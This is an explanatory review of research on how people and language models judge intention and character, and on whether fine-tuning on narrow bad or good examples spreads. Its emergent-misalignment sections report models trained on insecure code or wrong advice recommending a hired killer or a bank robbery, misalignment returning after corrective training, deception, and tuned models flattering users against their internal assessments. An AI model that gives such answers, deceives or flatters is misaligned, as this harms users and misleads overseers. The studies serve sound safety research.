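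Uttich and Lombrozo studied expectations about future behaviour, which are closer to a judgment of character. They asked 156 students to predict what a chairman and a doctor would do the following month. Some read that both had caused a helpful side effect, some read that both had caused a harmful one, and the rest were told nothing about their past behaviour. Students expected the worst behaviour from those who had caused harm, but they also expected worse behaviour from those who had helped than from those they knew nothing about. People may think less of someone for saying they don't care about a benefit, even when the benefit occurs.

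After the chairman harmed the environment, students thought he was more likely to harm it again and to violate ethical standards in general. The second prediction suggests they had inferred something broader than his attitude to the environment. For the doctor, the differences between harm and help could have been due to chance.

These students didn't say whether the side effects were intentional, so the experiment can't show that judgments of character influence judgments of intent. Researchers could ask the same people to make both judgments and see whether those whose opinion of the chairman's character changes most are also the most likely to call the harm intentional. They would need to vary the order of the questions, because someone who has just called the harm intentional may feel obliged to think worse of him.

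## Do language models reproduce these asymmetries when they judge stories?

Language models trained to follow instructions call harmful side effects more intentional than helpful ones, as people do. Base models rate the two almost equally, though that may be because they use rating scales badly. There is much less evidence about whether models give bad acts more weight than good ones when they judge character.

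### Before and after instruction training

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave 80 short stories to base models and to versions of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. Half the stories had a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, even though he knows it will kill babies, and he doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

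The researchers collected 283 answers to each story from each model to match the number of people in an earlier study. The table shows the average ratings. The gap is the rating for harm minus the rating for help, and a model's size is its number of parameters, or adjustable values.

| Model and size | Gap in base model | Harm, tuned model | Help, tuned model | Gap in tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
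| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| 22 people | – | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

In the study's three main models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap was between 0.06 and 0.51 before instruction training and between 1.60 and 3.83 after it. The largest Gemma model had a gap of 6.07, almost twice the human gap. The gap grew with size among the Gemma models but not between the two Llama models.

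Tuned models don't always answer as people do, even when they show the asymmetry. Four of the six rated helpful side effects above the midpoint of the scale, while the human group rated them slightly below it. If given Knobe's yes-or-no question, these models might well answer that the chairman helped the environment intentionally, which most of Knobe's participants denied.

Raimondi and colleagues consider their results consistent with *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which they cite for the claim that models often exaggerate human biases. Their figures support this only for the two larger Gemma models, since the other four models had smaller gaps than the human group. The human group is also a weak basis for comparison, because its 22 members rated only 20 of the 80 stories. A model that exaggerates human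 biases when deciding what to do in a dilemma also may not exaggerate them when judging what someone else intended.

Raimondi and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer (one step in the processing of text) of a tuned model with the base model's activity for the same story. The gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma. The altered models did about as well as before on four standard tests of general ability.

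### Can base models use a rating scale?

A base model continues text, and a number from 0 to 10 is only one possible continuation of a story and a question. If the numbers it produces depend little on the story, its ratings of harm and help will be close together whatever it has learned about intention. In five of the six base models, the average ratings for harm and help were both between 3.5 and 5, and in the sixth they were both just above 5. Ratings this near the middle of the scale are weak evidence that a model has no asymmetry.

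In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 rate people's motives from 1 to 6. Some texts stated a motive outright, and others stated the opposite motive. The tuned version's ratings of these two kinds of text differed by 2.3 to 2.7 points, but the base version's differed by only 0.45 to 0.50, even with four example ratings. Wu and Shi concluded that the two versions' ratings were not worth comparing.

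The base version of Gemma 4 therefore shrank a difference that was plain in the text by a factor of about five. If the older base models did the same, Llama 3.1's tuned gap of 1.60 would appear as about 0.3 in its base version, and the 9-billion Gemma's tuned gap of 3.83 as about 0.8. The actual base gaps were 0.24 and 0.51. So base models' poor use of the scale could account for most of the apparent effect of instruction training in these two models. It accounts for less in the other four, whose base gaps were well below a fifth of their tuned gaps, unless those base models used the scale even worse than Gemma 4 did.

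Raimondi and colleagues also found that the internal activity of base models barely differed between harmful and helpful stories. This comparison doesn't depend on the rating scale, but it doesn't measure judged intention, since a story about dead babies and one about healthy babies also differ in other ways. The single-layer result is also ambiguous. Replacing a layer passes the base model's processing of the story to the rest of the tuned model. If the gap then disappears, the model may be judging intention evenly, or it may have lost the information it needed to judge intention.

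Researchers could settle much of this by adding stories in which the intention is obvious. In one version Bill would release the gadget to kill babies, and in another he would not know it was dangerous. The difference between those two ratings would show how much of the scale a model uses, and researchers could report the side-effect gap as a share of that difference. They could also skip numerical ratings and measure how likely the model is to continue the story with "on purpose" or "by accident".

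### Familiar stories and identical answers

A model has probably read the famous chairman story many times, along with accounts of how people respond, so it could give the usual answers from memory. Raimondi and colleagues used published stories modelled on well-known experiments, so their results don't rule this out. Memory alone wouldn't explain why the base models showed so little asymmetry, since they had presumably read the same texts. But instruction training may make a model better at using what it has read to answer questions.

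Newly written stories would be a better test, especially if their side effects were morally neutral and either followed or broke a convention, like the colour of the Gizmos. If a model has only learned the familiar pattern, the gap in its ratings should be much smaller for an unfamiliar convention. Neutral side effects would also show whether tuned models simply give a high rating to anything as terrible as killing babies.

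A more basic problem in early studies was that a model sometimes gave nearly the same answer every time. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) ran 14 studies from *Many Labs 2* on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. In six of them, at least 99% of the model's answers to an important question were the same, although people had disagreed about it.

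One of the six used the chairman stories and asked how much blame or praise he deserved. All 520 answers about the harm gave him the most blame possible, and 99% of the 520 about the help gave him the most praise. This suggests that GPT-3.5 lacked people's tendency to blame the chairman much more than they praise him. But when Park and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, an extreme asymmetry appeared, with 94% of the answers about the harm still giving the most blame and 96% of those about the help giving no praise. In both orders, nearly every answer about praise was the last option on the list.

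Asking a model to answer as different kinds of people doesn't always make its answers more varied. Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random personal details, such as age and religion, then asked whether it was permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. All 982 answers said it wasn't.

Raimondi and colleagues avoided the problem of order by asking for a number, and they got more varied answers by varying the model's randomness. They point out that their 283 answers don't represent 283 independent people. The highly statistically significant difference between base and tuned models is therefore mainly evidence that the same models would rate the same stories similarly again. It is much weaker evidence of how they would rate other stories.

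Models also make some of the finer distinctions people make about intention. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) compared harm as a side effect with harm used as a means to an end. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both rated harm as more intentional when it was a means, and also when the person could have avoided it. The two models' ratings of intention were only weakly correlated (0.30), so a result from one model may not hold for another. All the outcomes were harmful, so the study couldn't test the side-effect effect.

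### Do bad acts get extra weight?

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) comes closest to testing the negativity effect in models. It rated both single acts and people described by several acts with Elo scores, a method used in chess to rank players from the results of many games. Across 160 descriptions and ten models, the sum of the scores for a person's acts predicted that person's score well. The main exception was that an extremely good act counted for more in a description than alone. In one comparison, all ten models ranked one person above another whose acts had a higher total score.

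People's judgments look more like averages than sums. The exception in the models favours good acts, the opposite of a negativity effect. This exception fits better with Birnbaum's finding that extreme traits get more weight than moderate ones.

But a model that adds up scores could still give much more weight to a theft than to a returned wallet. Multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the earlier example, is the same as adding their logarithms. The theft would score −3.0 for honesty and the returned wallet +0.6, so a judge who adds them without bias would still be strongly suspicious, at −2.4. The asymmetry may therefore already be in the scores of the single acts. A proper test would first match good and bad acts for extremity on a separate scale, as psychologists do with people.

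Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including negativity bias. For negativity bias, they described an object with three good features and three bad ones, and asked the model which group had more weight. They then replaced every feature with its opposite and asked again. A model showed the bias if it gave more weight to the bad group both times. GPT-4o averaged about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

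Reversing the features is sensible, since a model might otherwise choose the bad group only because those features mattered more. But the test concerned objects in business decisions, and a general bias against bad features wouldn't show how a model judges honesty. The test also relied on models' own reports of which features had more weight, instead of calculating the weights from their overall judgments, and those reports may be wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones could give different results.

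### Charitable answers

A model may describe someone more favourably than its internal information supports. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) studied the impressions that three small models form of people who write to them. Each model wrote messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". The researchers then asked the same model whether the writer seemed warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

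When the writer asked "What is your impression of me?", the answers matched the original traits 48% to 57% of the time, close to chance, because the models tended to answer positively whatever the message. When the question was about a text's author, 60% to 81% of the answers matched. Models without instruction training were also unreliable but did not always favour positive answers, so the training may have taught models to flatter.

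Deas and McKeown did better by training probes, simple programs that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes identified warmth correctly about 80% to 90% of the time and competence about 75% to 85%. So a model can encode that a writer seems cold even when it gives the writer the opposite answer, and a study that relies on its answers could miss a negativity effect. But these impressions came mostly from how people wrote, and a rude message isn't an immoral act like theft. "Warm" also combines friendliness with honesty, which Goodwin objected to. The study didn't test how impressions change when someone later behaves differently.

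Wu and Shi found that models from 2026 judged a doctor's motives for reporting fraud more charitably than people did. In their story, the doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave, and either keeps quiet or reports him to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Four of Anthropic's Claude models and 867 people rated the doctor's motives from 1 to 6. When the doctor reported the fraud, the models rated the wish to help others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm or humiliate someone 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

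The difference was clearer when Gemma 4 and 201 people explained in their own words why an employee in a similar story had acted as he did. Depending on what the employee did, 8.5% to 16.3% of the people's answers mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's. When the researchers added a grudge to the story, 55% to 93% of the model's answers mentioned such a motive. So the model can attribute malice to a character, but it rarely does so unless the story includes a reason for it.

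Flattery explains only part of this. Wu and Shi used probes to examine Gemma 4 and found that its low ratings for selfish and hostile motives matched weak signals inside the model, so the ratings didn't seem to understate a harsher internal assessment. But its high ratings for duty and concern for others were well above what its internal activity suggested. The probes could have missed other ways the model represents motives. The researchers could examine only Gemma this way, because outsiders can't see the internal activity of the Claude models.

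Gemma 4 rated the doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on every motive, good and bad. Its favorable judgments of those who reported could be consistent with tuned models' tendency to call harmful side effects intentional, if a model's judgment of an act affects what it infers about the person's mind. Reporting a fraud would then suggest good motives, and killing babies would suggest intent. To test this, researchers would have to give the same model both kinds of story and vary whether the act was good or bad.

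Agreement about character can also hide these differences. In an earlier study by Wu and Shi, five models ranked the doctor's moral character across the four versions in the same order as people, yet they attributed better motives to him than people did when he reported the fraud. A model that reproduces people's verdicts may therefore reach them differently.

### Competence, blame and trust

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) is the most relevant of these studies to judgments of competence. It examined whether models attribute success and failure to a person's effort and traits or to outside causes, and how the person's identity changes the explanation. When the models compared two people with different identities, they gave both less personal credit for success and more personal blame for failure. This does not necessarily contradict the competence reversal, in which success counts for more, because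 the study measured how identity changes explanations. A model could blame someone for failing an exam while still considering the failure weak evidence of low ability.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared 32 models with human experts on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The larger models agreed with the experts more often, though still not on every question. Some of the factors people use, such as whether someone acted freely or could have foreseen the outcome, were also detectable inside the models and affected their judgments in the expected direction. All the outcomes were bad, so the study can't show whether models blame more readily than they praise.

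None of these studies tests cue diagnosticity in models, or whether a brilliant success outweighs a stupid mistake when models judge ability. None tests whether models revise good impressions more easily than bad ones, whether bad news lowers their trust more than good news raises it, or whether apology and denial work differently after dishonesty than after incompetence.

Diagnosticity would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask a model how likely an honest person is to steal from a colleague, and how likely a dishonest person is. In a separate conversation, they could say that a man has a 50% chance of being dishonest, add that he stole from a colleague, and ask for a new estimate. If the model's first answers were 1% and 20%, as in the earlier example, its new estimate should be about 95%. The same method would work for hard and easy mathematics problems. People's judgment of the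 thief might influence their stated expectations, but a model's can't, because each question is asked in a new conversation.

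## Does training a model on bad acts spread further than training it on good acts?

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in unrelated situations. Emergent alignment is the corresponding improvement from training on one narrow kind of good behaviour. The effects of bad training seemed to spread further in most experiments, but most of those experiments started with a model that already behaved well, so good training had almost nothing left to improve.

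### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw and did not warn the user. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

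After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The model suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a killer. After the same training, GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers about half the time.

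Another copy of GPT-4o, trained in almost the same way but on secure code, didn't behave like this. Neither did a copy trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for flaws. So the cause wasn't simply extra training on code.

The 20% rate depends on the choice of questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the team picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

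The secure-code result is weak evidence that good training doesn't spread. The original GPT-4o had given no misaligned answers to these questions, so good training could not have lowered that number. It also rarely wrote insecure code, so the secure examples mostly showed it what it already did.

### Bad advice and good advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice instead of code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested each copy on 44 prompts.

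Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct advice did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, a model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may partly explain this, because training on obviously wrong answers produced absurd replies more often, and the researchers counted those as incoherent rather than misaligned.

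Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The spread of bad advice therefore doesn't depend on undoing safety training. But this model gave misaligned answers only 7% of the time at the start, mostly in a few narrow areas, so good advice could lower that rate by at most 7 percentage points.

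Training on good examples looks much more powerful when a model has just become misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on harmless examples, and 200 of these were enough to remove the misalignment. This might suggest that good behaviour spreads further than bad.

That comparison favors the good examples. GPT-4o had learned to behave well during its original training, and training on insecure code may have left most of that learning intact. Restoring behavior a model has already learned can take much less training than teaching it new behavior. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to measure how few bad examples it takes to make a model misbehave again after training on good examples has corrected it.

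The repair may also be less complete than it looks. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, said his team had tried corrective fine-tuning on misaligned models. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned under ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the original training examples. So a model retrained on 200 good examples could pass a general test and still keep some of what it had learned from the bad ones.

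### Evidence for emergent alignment

Testing whether good training spreads requires a model that starts out behaving badly. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues made one for *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026) by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. When they gave it 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, 92.1% of its responses were harmful.

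They then fine-tuned copies of this model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. In the narrow versions, the harmful requests were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The safe answers followed one of four sets of principles: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; virtue ethics, which starts from good character; and subordination to human authority. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses across all 240 requests.

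| Principles behind the safe answers | Trained on many kinds of harm | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
| Subordination | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

Even the weakest narrow training, on harassment with the subordinate principles, cut the rate of harmful responses by about 56 percentage points. The rate also fell for kinds of harm that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. Training on harassment lowered it from 97.6% to between 32% and 44% for chemical and biological weapons, and training on illegal acts lowered it from 90.7% to between 13% and 29% for misinformation.

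The training may have spread a habit of refusing rather than good values. All four sets of principles led to refusals, and HarmBench counts a refusal as safe, so a model could score much better by learning to decline any request that sounds dangerous. Betley and colleagues instead measured whether a model gives malicious answers to harmless questions. Their insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, while models they trained to accept such requests didn't show the same broad misalignment. The 56-point improvement and the 20-point deterioration therefore measure different things.

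Del Pinal and colleagues have some evidence that more than refusal spread. When they asked the models whether they would endorse various ethical statements, the two narrow deontological models gave the duty-based answer 94% and 96% of the time, compared with 63% for the original model. However, the safe answers had explained each refusal in terms of one ethical theory, so the models may have learned a way of talking about ethics rather than a set of values.

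The experiment also lacked a control trained only on 1,000 ordinary helpful answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the safety examples rather than the other 500 answers. No copy was trained on harmful examples either, but doing so would have revealed little, since a model that is already harmful 92.1% of the time can get only 7.9 points worse.

A student in a Harvard course on AI safety ran a small experiment using questions that call for judgment rather than refusal. The student trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 6,000 answers to bioethics questions, then tested it on environmental policy. The model's average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples had failed.

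It isn't clear that the ethical content of the training caused this improvement. The answers' coherence score also rose, from 81.8 to 84.9, and GPT-4o wrote the training answers and graded the results. In a separate test, training the same model on its own answers to everyday requests with no particular moral theme raised its alignment score on general questions from 76.6 to 87.9. With such a small model, higher alignment scores may partly reflect better answers in general.

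### The problem of the starting point

If a model gives good answers 98% of the time, bad training can lower this figure by as much as 98 points, while good training can raise it by only 2. The bad training will almost certainly look more powerful, even if the two are equally effective.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that one course of bad training divides the odds of a good answer by 12.25 and one course of good training multiplies them by 12.25, so the two are equally strong. The table shows what would happen to models with different starting points.

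| Good answers at the start | After bad training | After good training | Fall | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 99.8% | 18 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 42.5 points | 42.5 points |
| 2% | 0.2% | 20% | 1.8 points | 18 points |

A researcher who studied only the first model would report that bad training spreads ten times as far as good training, and one who studied only the last would report the opposite. Betley and colleagues' experiment resembles the first case, and Del Pinal and colleagues' resembles the second.

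Evans told Qureshi that he would expect training a misaligned model on very ethical behaviour in a narrow domain to improve its behaviour in other domains too, and that in this sense "there'd be a symmetry". Del Pinal and colleagues' results support the prediction that good training can spread, but they don't show that it spreads as far as bad training does.

Comparing odds instead of percentage points doesn't show which training had the stronger effect. Del Pinal and colleagues' narrow training divided the odds of a harmful response by about 21 in the weakest case and 111 in the strongest. The figure for insecure code depends on how often the original GPT-4o would have given a misaligned answer, which can't be determined from a test score of 0%. Training on insecure code multiplied the odds by about 50 if the true rate was 1 in 200, or by about 500 if it was 1 in 2,000. The bad training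 could therefore have had a weaker or a stronger effect than the good training, and the differences between the models and the tests add to the uncertainty.

Researchers can partly overcome the problem of a zero score by measuring how likely a model is to choose a misaligned answer, even one it would hardly ever give. This could show a small improvement that never appears in the model's actual answers. Betley and colleagues measured this likelihood in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It rose steadily during training on insecure code. During training on secure code, it changed quickly at first and then levelled off or fell.

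Evans also described a practical asymmetry that would remain even if both kinds of training spread equally well. Developers need a model to behave well almost every time. If a billion people use a chatbot each month and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing seriously misaligned behaviour, about a million people will see it each month. In the table, bad training takes the first model from good to dangerous, while good training takes the last model from 2% to 20%, a large improvement that still leaves it useless.

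Developers also want a particular kind of good behaviour. Evans mentioned that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models runs to about 100 pages and gives detailed guidance on matters such as balancing ethics against what the user wants. Almost any departure from this behaviour counts as a failure, whether the model becomes a Nazi sympathiser or stops caring about people. So even training with no moral direction is more likely to worsen a carefully aligned model than to improve it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that secure code slightly lowered alignment too, so they measured the effect of insecure code against a secure-code control rather than against the original model.

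### How often does bad training spread?

Training a model on bad acts doesn't always have broad effects. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models separately on the insecure and secure code, twice each with different random settings. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model grade the endings from 0 to 10. Insecure code produced significantly worse endings than secure code in both runs for only two of the 12 models, in one run for three, and in neither run for the other seven.

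Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect reliably, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The affected models became measurably more misaligned late in training, after they had learned, on average, 93% of the task of writing insecure code, so developers could often avoid the problem by stopping early.

Models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (the correlation between starting score and change was −0.60). The starting score alone could produce this pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that training on insecure code reduces the alignment a model already has, but they accept that some models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

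In a smaller replication, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues also found a weaker effect than the original. They trained GPT-4o once on the same 6,000 examples, and about 6% of its answers to the original eight questions were misaligned. Training on insecure code had very little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, but training on dangerous medical advice had a much larger one. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of secure and insecure code, each with its own tag, and the secure-code tag did not improve alignment. They suggest that earlier training had already aligned their models, leaving little room for improvement.

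How far the effects of training spread therefore depends on the kind of bad behaviour as well as the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared 13 sets of bad training examples on eight open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in these models, although it did make some other bad behaviour, particularly discrimination, more common. Other training sets had broad effects even on models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, the researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility.

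### A benchmark with matched controls

EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, comes closer to a fair comparison of good and bad training. For 12 of the 13 training sets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. They tested both copies on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, using up to 3,202 questions. They left out questions from the domain of the training examples, so that a model trained on bad medical advice wouldn't count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

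They also adjusted for the starting point:

shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

The rate is how often the model shows the bad behaviour. If it rises from 10% to 55%, the shift is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, which is halfway from where the model started to behaving badly every time. Averaged over all behaviours and training sets, the shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The training method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8-27B to have much effect. Ministral-3-14B also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its shift. The shifts for the copies trained on good answers were close to zero.

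The formula suits only changes for the worse, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that bad training spreads and good training doesn't. Suppose good training cuts the rate of a bad behaviour from 10% to 5%. The formula divides this change by the 90 percentage points the rate could have risen. The result is −0.05/0.90, or about −0.06, which seems negligible. But the rate could have fallen by only 10 points, so the training achieved half of the possible improvement.

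Deception offers a better test, because the original models behaved deceptively in 46% to 70% of cases, so they had plenty of room to improve. Bad training made deception more common in all eight models, though only barely in Qwen3.8-27B. If good training had spread strongly, deception should have fallen well below its starting rate. An average shift close to zero doesn't rule out such a fall. If good training halved deception from 50% to 25% and changed nothing else, the shift for deception would be −0.5, but the average over the eight behaviours would be only −0.06. We would need to compare deception in the copies trained on good answers with deception in those trained on bad answers.

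EMERGE also used only one training run for each combination of model and training set, so its statistical intervals don't show how much the results would vary between runs. Schreiber and Goldstein found that this variation could determine whether an effect appeared at all.

### Equal doses from a neutral start

None of these studies gave equal amounts of good and bad training to a model that started halfway between good and bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues came closest when they trained one version of a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the secure code and another on the insecure code. The models answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their questions inside a small web program and looked for misaligned content in the output. Only the version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate.

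A gap between the model trained on insecure code and the one trained on secure code can't show which training had more effect. Insecure code might have made the model worse, secure code might have made it better, or both. To find out, researchers would need to know how the base model answered the same questions before either kind of training. Even without assistant training, the base model may not be neutral, because it may have learned from ordinary text that most people give decent answers.

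Results from base models also conflict. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in their base model than in its instruction-trained counterpart after the same insecure-code training. Schreiber and Goldstein found the reverse with DeepSeek-V3.1. The gap between secure and insecure training on their 10-point scale was 3.06 and 4.42 points in two runs of the normal version, but only 1.34 and 2.29 in the base version, where only the larger gap was statistically significant. The base version's smaller gaps would make sense if much of the damage in the normal version came from losing alignment that the base version never had.

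Equal numbers of good and bad examples aren't necessarily equal doses of training. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the training answers more likely, so answers the model would have given anyway change it very little. 6,000 pieces of secure code were therefore a much smaller dose for GPT-4o than 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Del Pinal and colleagues' 500 safe answers were a large dose because their model had accepted nearly every harmful request.

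Researchers could make the doses of good and bad training more equal by choosing good and bad answers that the model is equally unlikely to give before training. Del Pinal and colleagues' method, with a shorter course of safety training, might also produce a suitable starting model, a version of Mistral 7B that gives harmful responses about half the time. Researchers could then train some copies of that model on good answers and others on bad answers to the same narrow set of requests, and the rate of harmful responses would have about as much room to fall as to rise.

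## Does an act reveal less when the situation calls for it?

A waiter who is polite to a rude customer may be patient, or he may want to keep his job. Discounting means giving an act less weight as evidence of character because the situation also explains it. People seem to discount good acts more readily than bad ones. Something similar to discounting happens when developers train language models. An instruction that explains bad behaviour can stop most of it from spreading, at least in ordinary tests.

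Edward Jones and Keith Davis set out the basic idea in their 1965 theory of correspondent inference. An inference is correspondent when it describes the person in the same terms as the act, such as calling someone dominant because they dominated a meeting. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, explain that the inference should be strongest when someone freely does something unexpected. If everyone supports a ban on alcohol, one person's vote for it reveals nothing distinctive about them.

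Harold Kelley's discounting principle, from the early 1970s, is that a possible cause of an act counts for less when other plausible causes are present. Kelley also proposed the reverse, that people should draw a stronger conclusion about someone who acts against the pressure of the situation.

### Essays on an assigned side

Jones and Harris asked 51 students to read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Some readers learned that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that the exam question had assigned him one. All of them then estimated his true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

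| Who chose the side | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The gap was only half as large for the assigned essays, so readers did discount them. But if the exam question fully explained what the writer said, there should have been no gap. Readers disagreed most about the writer assigned to defend Castro. The variance of their estimates was more than eight times as large as in any other group, so some probably relied on the essay and others on the exam question.

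In one of the two experiments in *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior*, most participants said that an essay written under constraint was not useful for judging the writer's attitude, then judged his attitude from it anyway. This is a reason to doubt that readers overlooked the exam question.

Readers have some reason to infer a writer's views from an assigned essay. In later experiments by Jones and Harris, some writers who were assigned a side wrote a balanced essay, and readers inferred that they opposed that side. If a half-hearted defence of Castro is evidence that the writer opposes him, a wholehearted defence must be at least weak evidence that the writer doesn't. Suppose 30% of Castro's opponents would write a half-hearted defence when told to defend him, but only 5% of his supporters would. A supporter would then be about 1.4 times as likely as an opponent to write a wholehearted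 defence (0.95/0.70). This would justify some difference in the views readers attribute to the writers of the two assigned essays, but probably a small one.

### Temptation and compulsion

In 1983, Glenn Reeder and John Spores tested whether people discount moral and immoral acts equally. Participants read about someone who behaved morally or immorally in a situation that encouraged either moral or immoral behavior, then judged that person's morality. They gave less credit for a good act that the situation encouraged than for one that went against it. But they inferred an immoral character from a bad act even if the situation had encouraged it.

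The result fits Reeder and Brewer's schema, in which rewards sway dishonest people but not honest ones. A reward for good behaviour therefore makes honest and dishonest people harder to tell apart, while a temptation to behave badly does not.

Discounting moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, the value at which an act reveals nothing. The table extends the earlier example of the wallet and the theft, again with invented numbers.

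| Act and situation | Probability if honest | Probability if dishonest | Likelihood ratio | Judgment from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wallet, no reward | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 for honesty | 64% honest |
| Returns a wallet, large reward | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 for honesty | 51% honest |
| Steals, no encouragement | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 for dishonesty | 95% dishonest |
| Steals, friends urge him on | 0.03 | 0.60 | 20 for dishonesty | 95% dishonest |
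| Steals, at gunpoint | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 for dishonesty | 51% dishonest |

Encouragement from friends makes theft three times as common among both honest and dishonest people, so the ratio between the two groups' theft rates stays the same. A judge who knows about the encouragement should still be 95% sure that the thief is dishonest. The participants in the 1983 study may therefore have noticed the situation and correctly decided that it made no difference to what the act revealed about character.

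Readers would be wrong if honest people gave in to temptation more often than readers assume. If honest people stole 20% of the time when their friends urged them to, the ratio would be only 3, and the judge should be 75% sure that the thief is dishonest.

A threat that would make anyone steal should change the judgment substantially, even if the judge isn't sure there was one. Suppose everyone steals when threatened, and there is a 10% chance that someone threatened the man. The probability of theft rises to 0.28 for a dishonest man and about 0.11 for an honest one, so the ratio falls from 20 to 2.6. The same chance that someone forced him to return a wallet lowers the ratio for returning it only from 1.8 to about 1.7. Strong evidence of bad character depends on honest people almost never doing the act, so even a small chance of a real excuse greatly weakens it.

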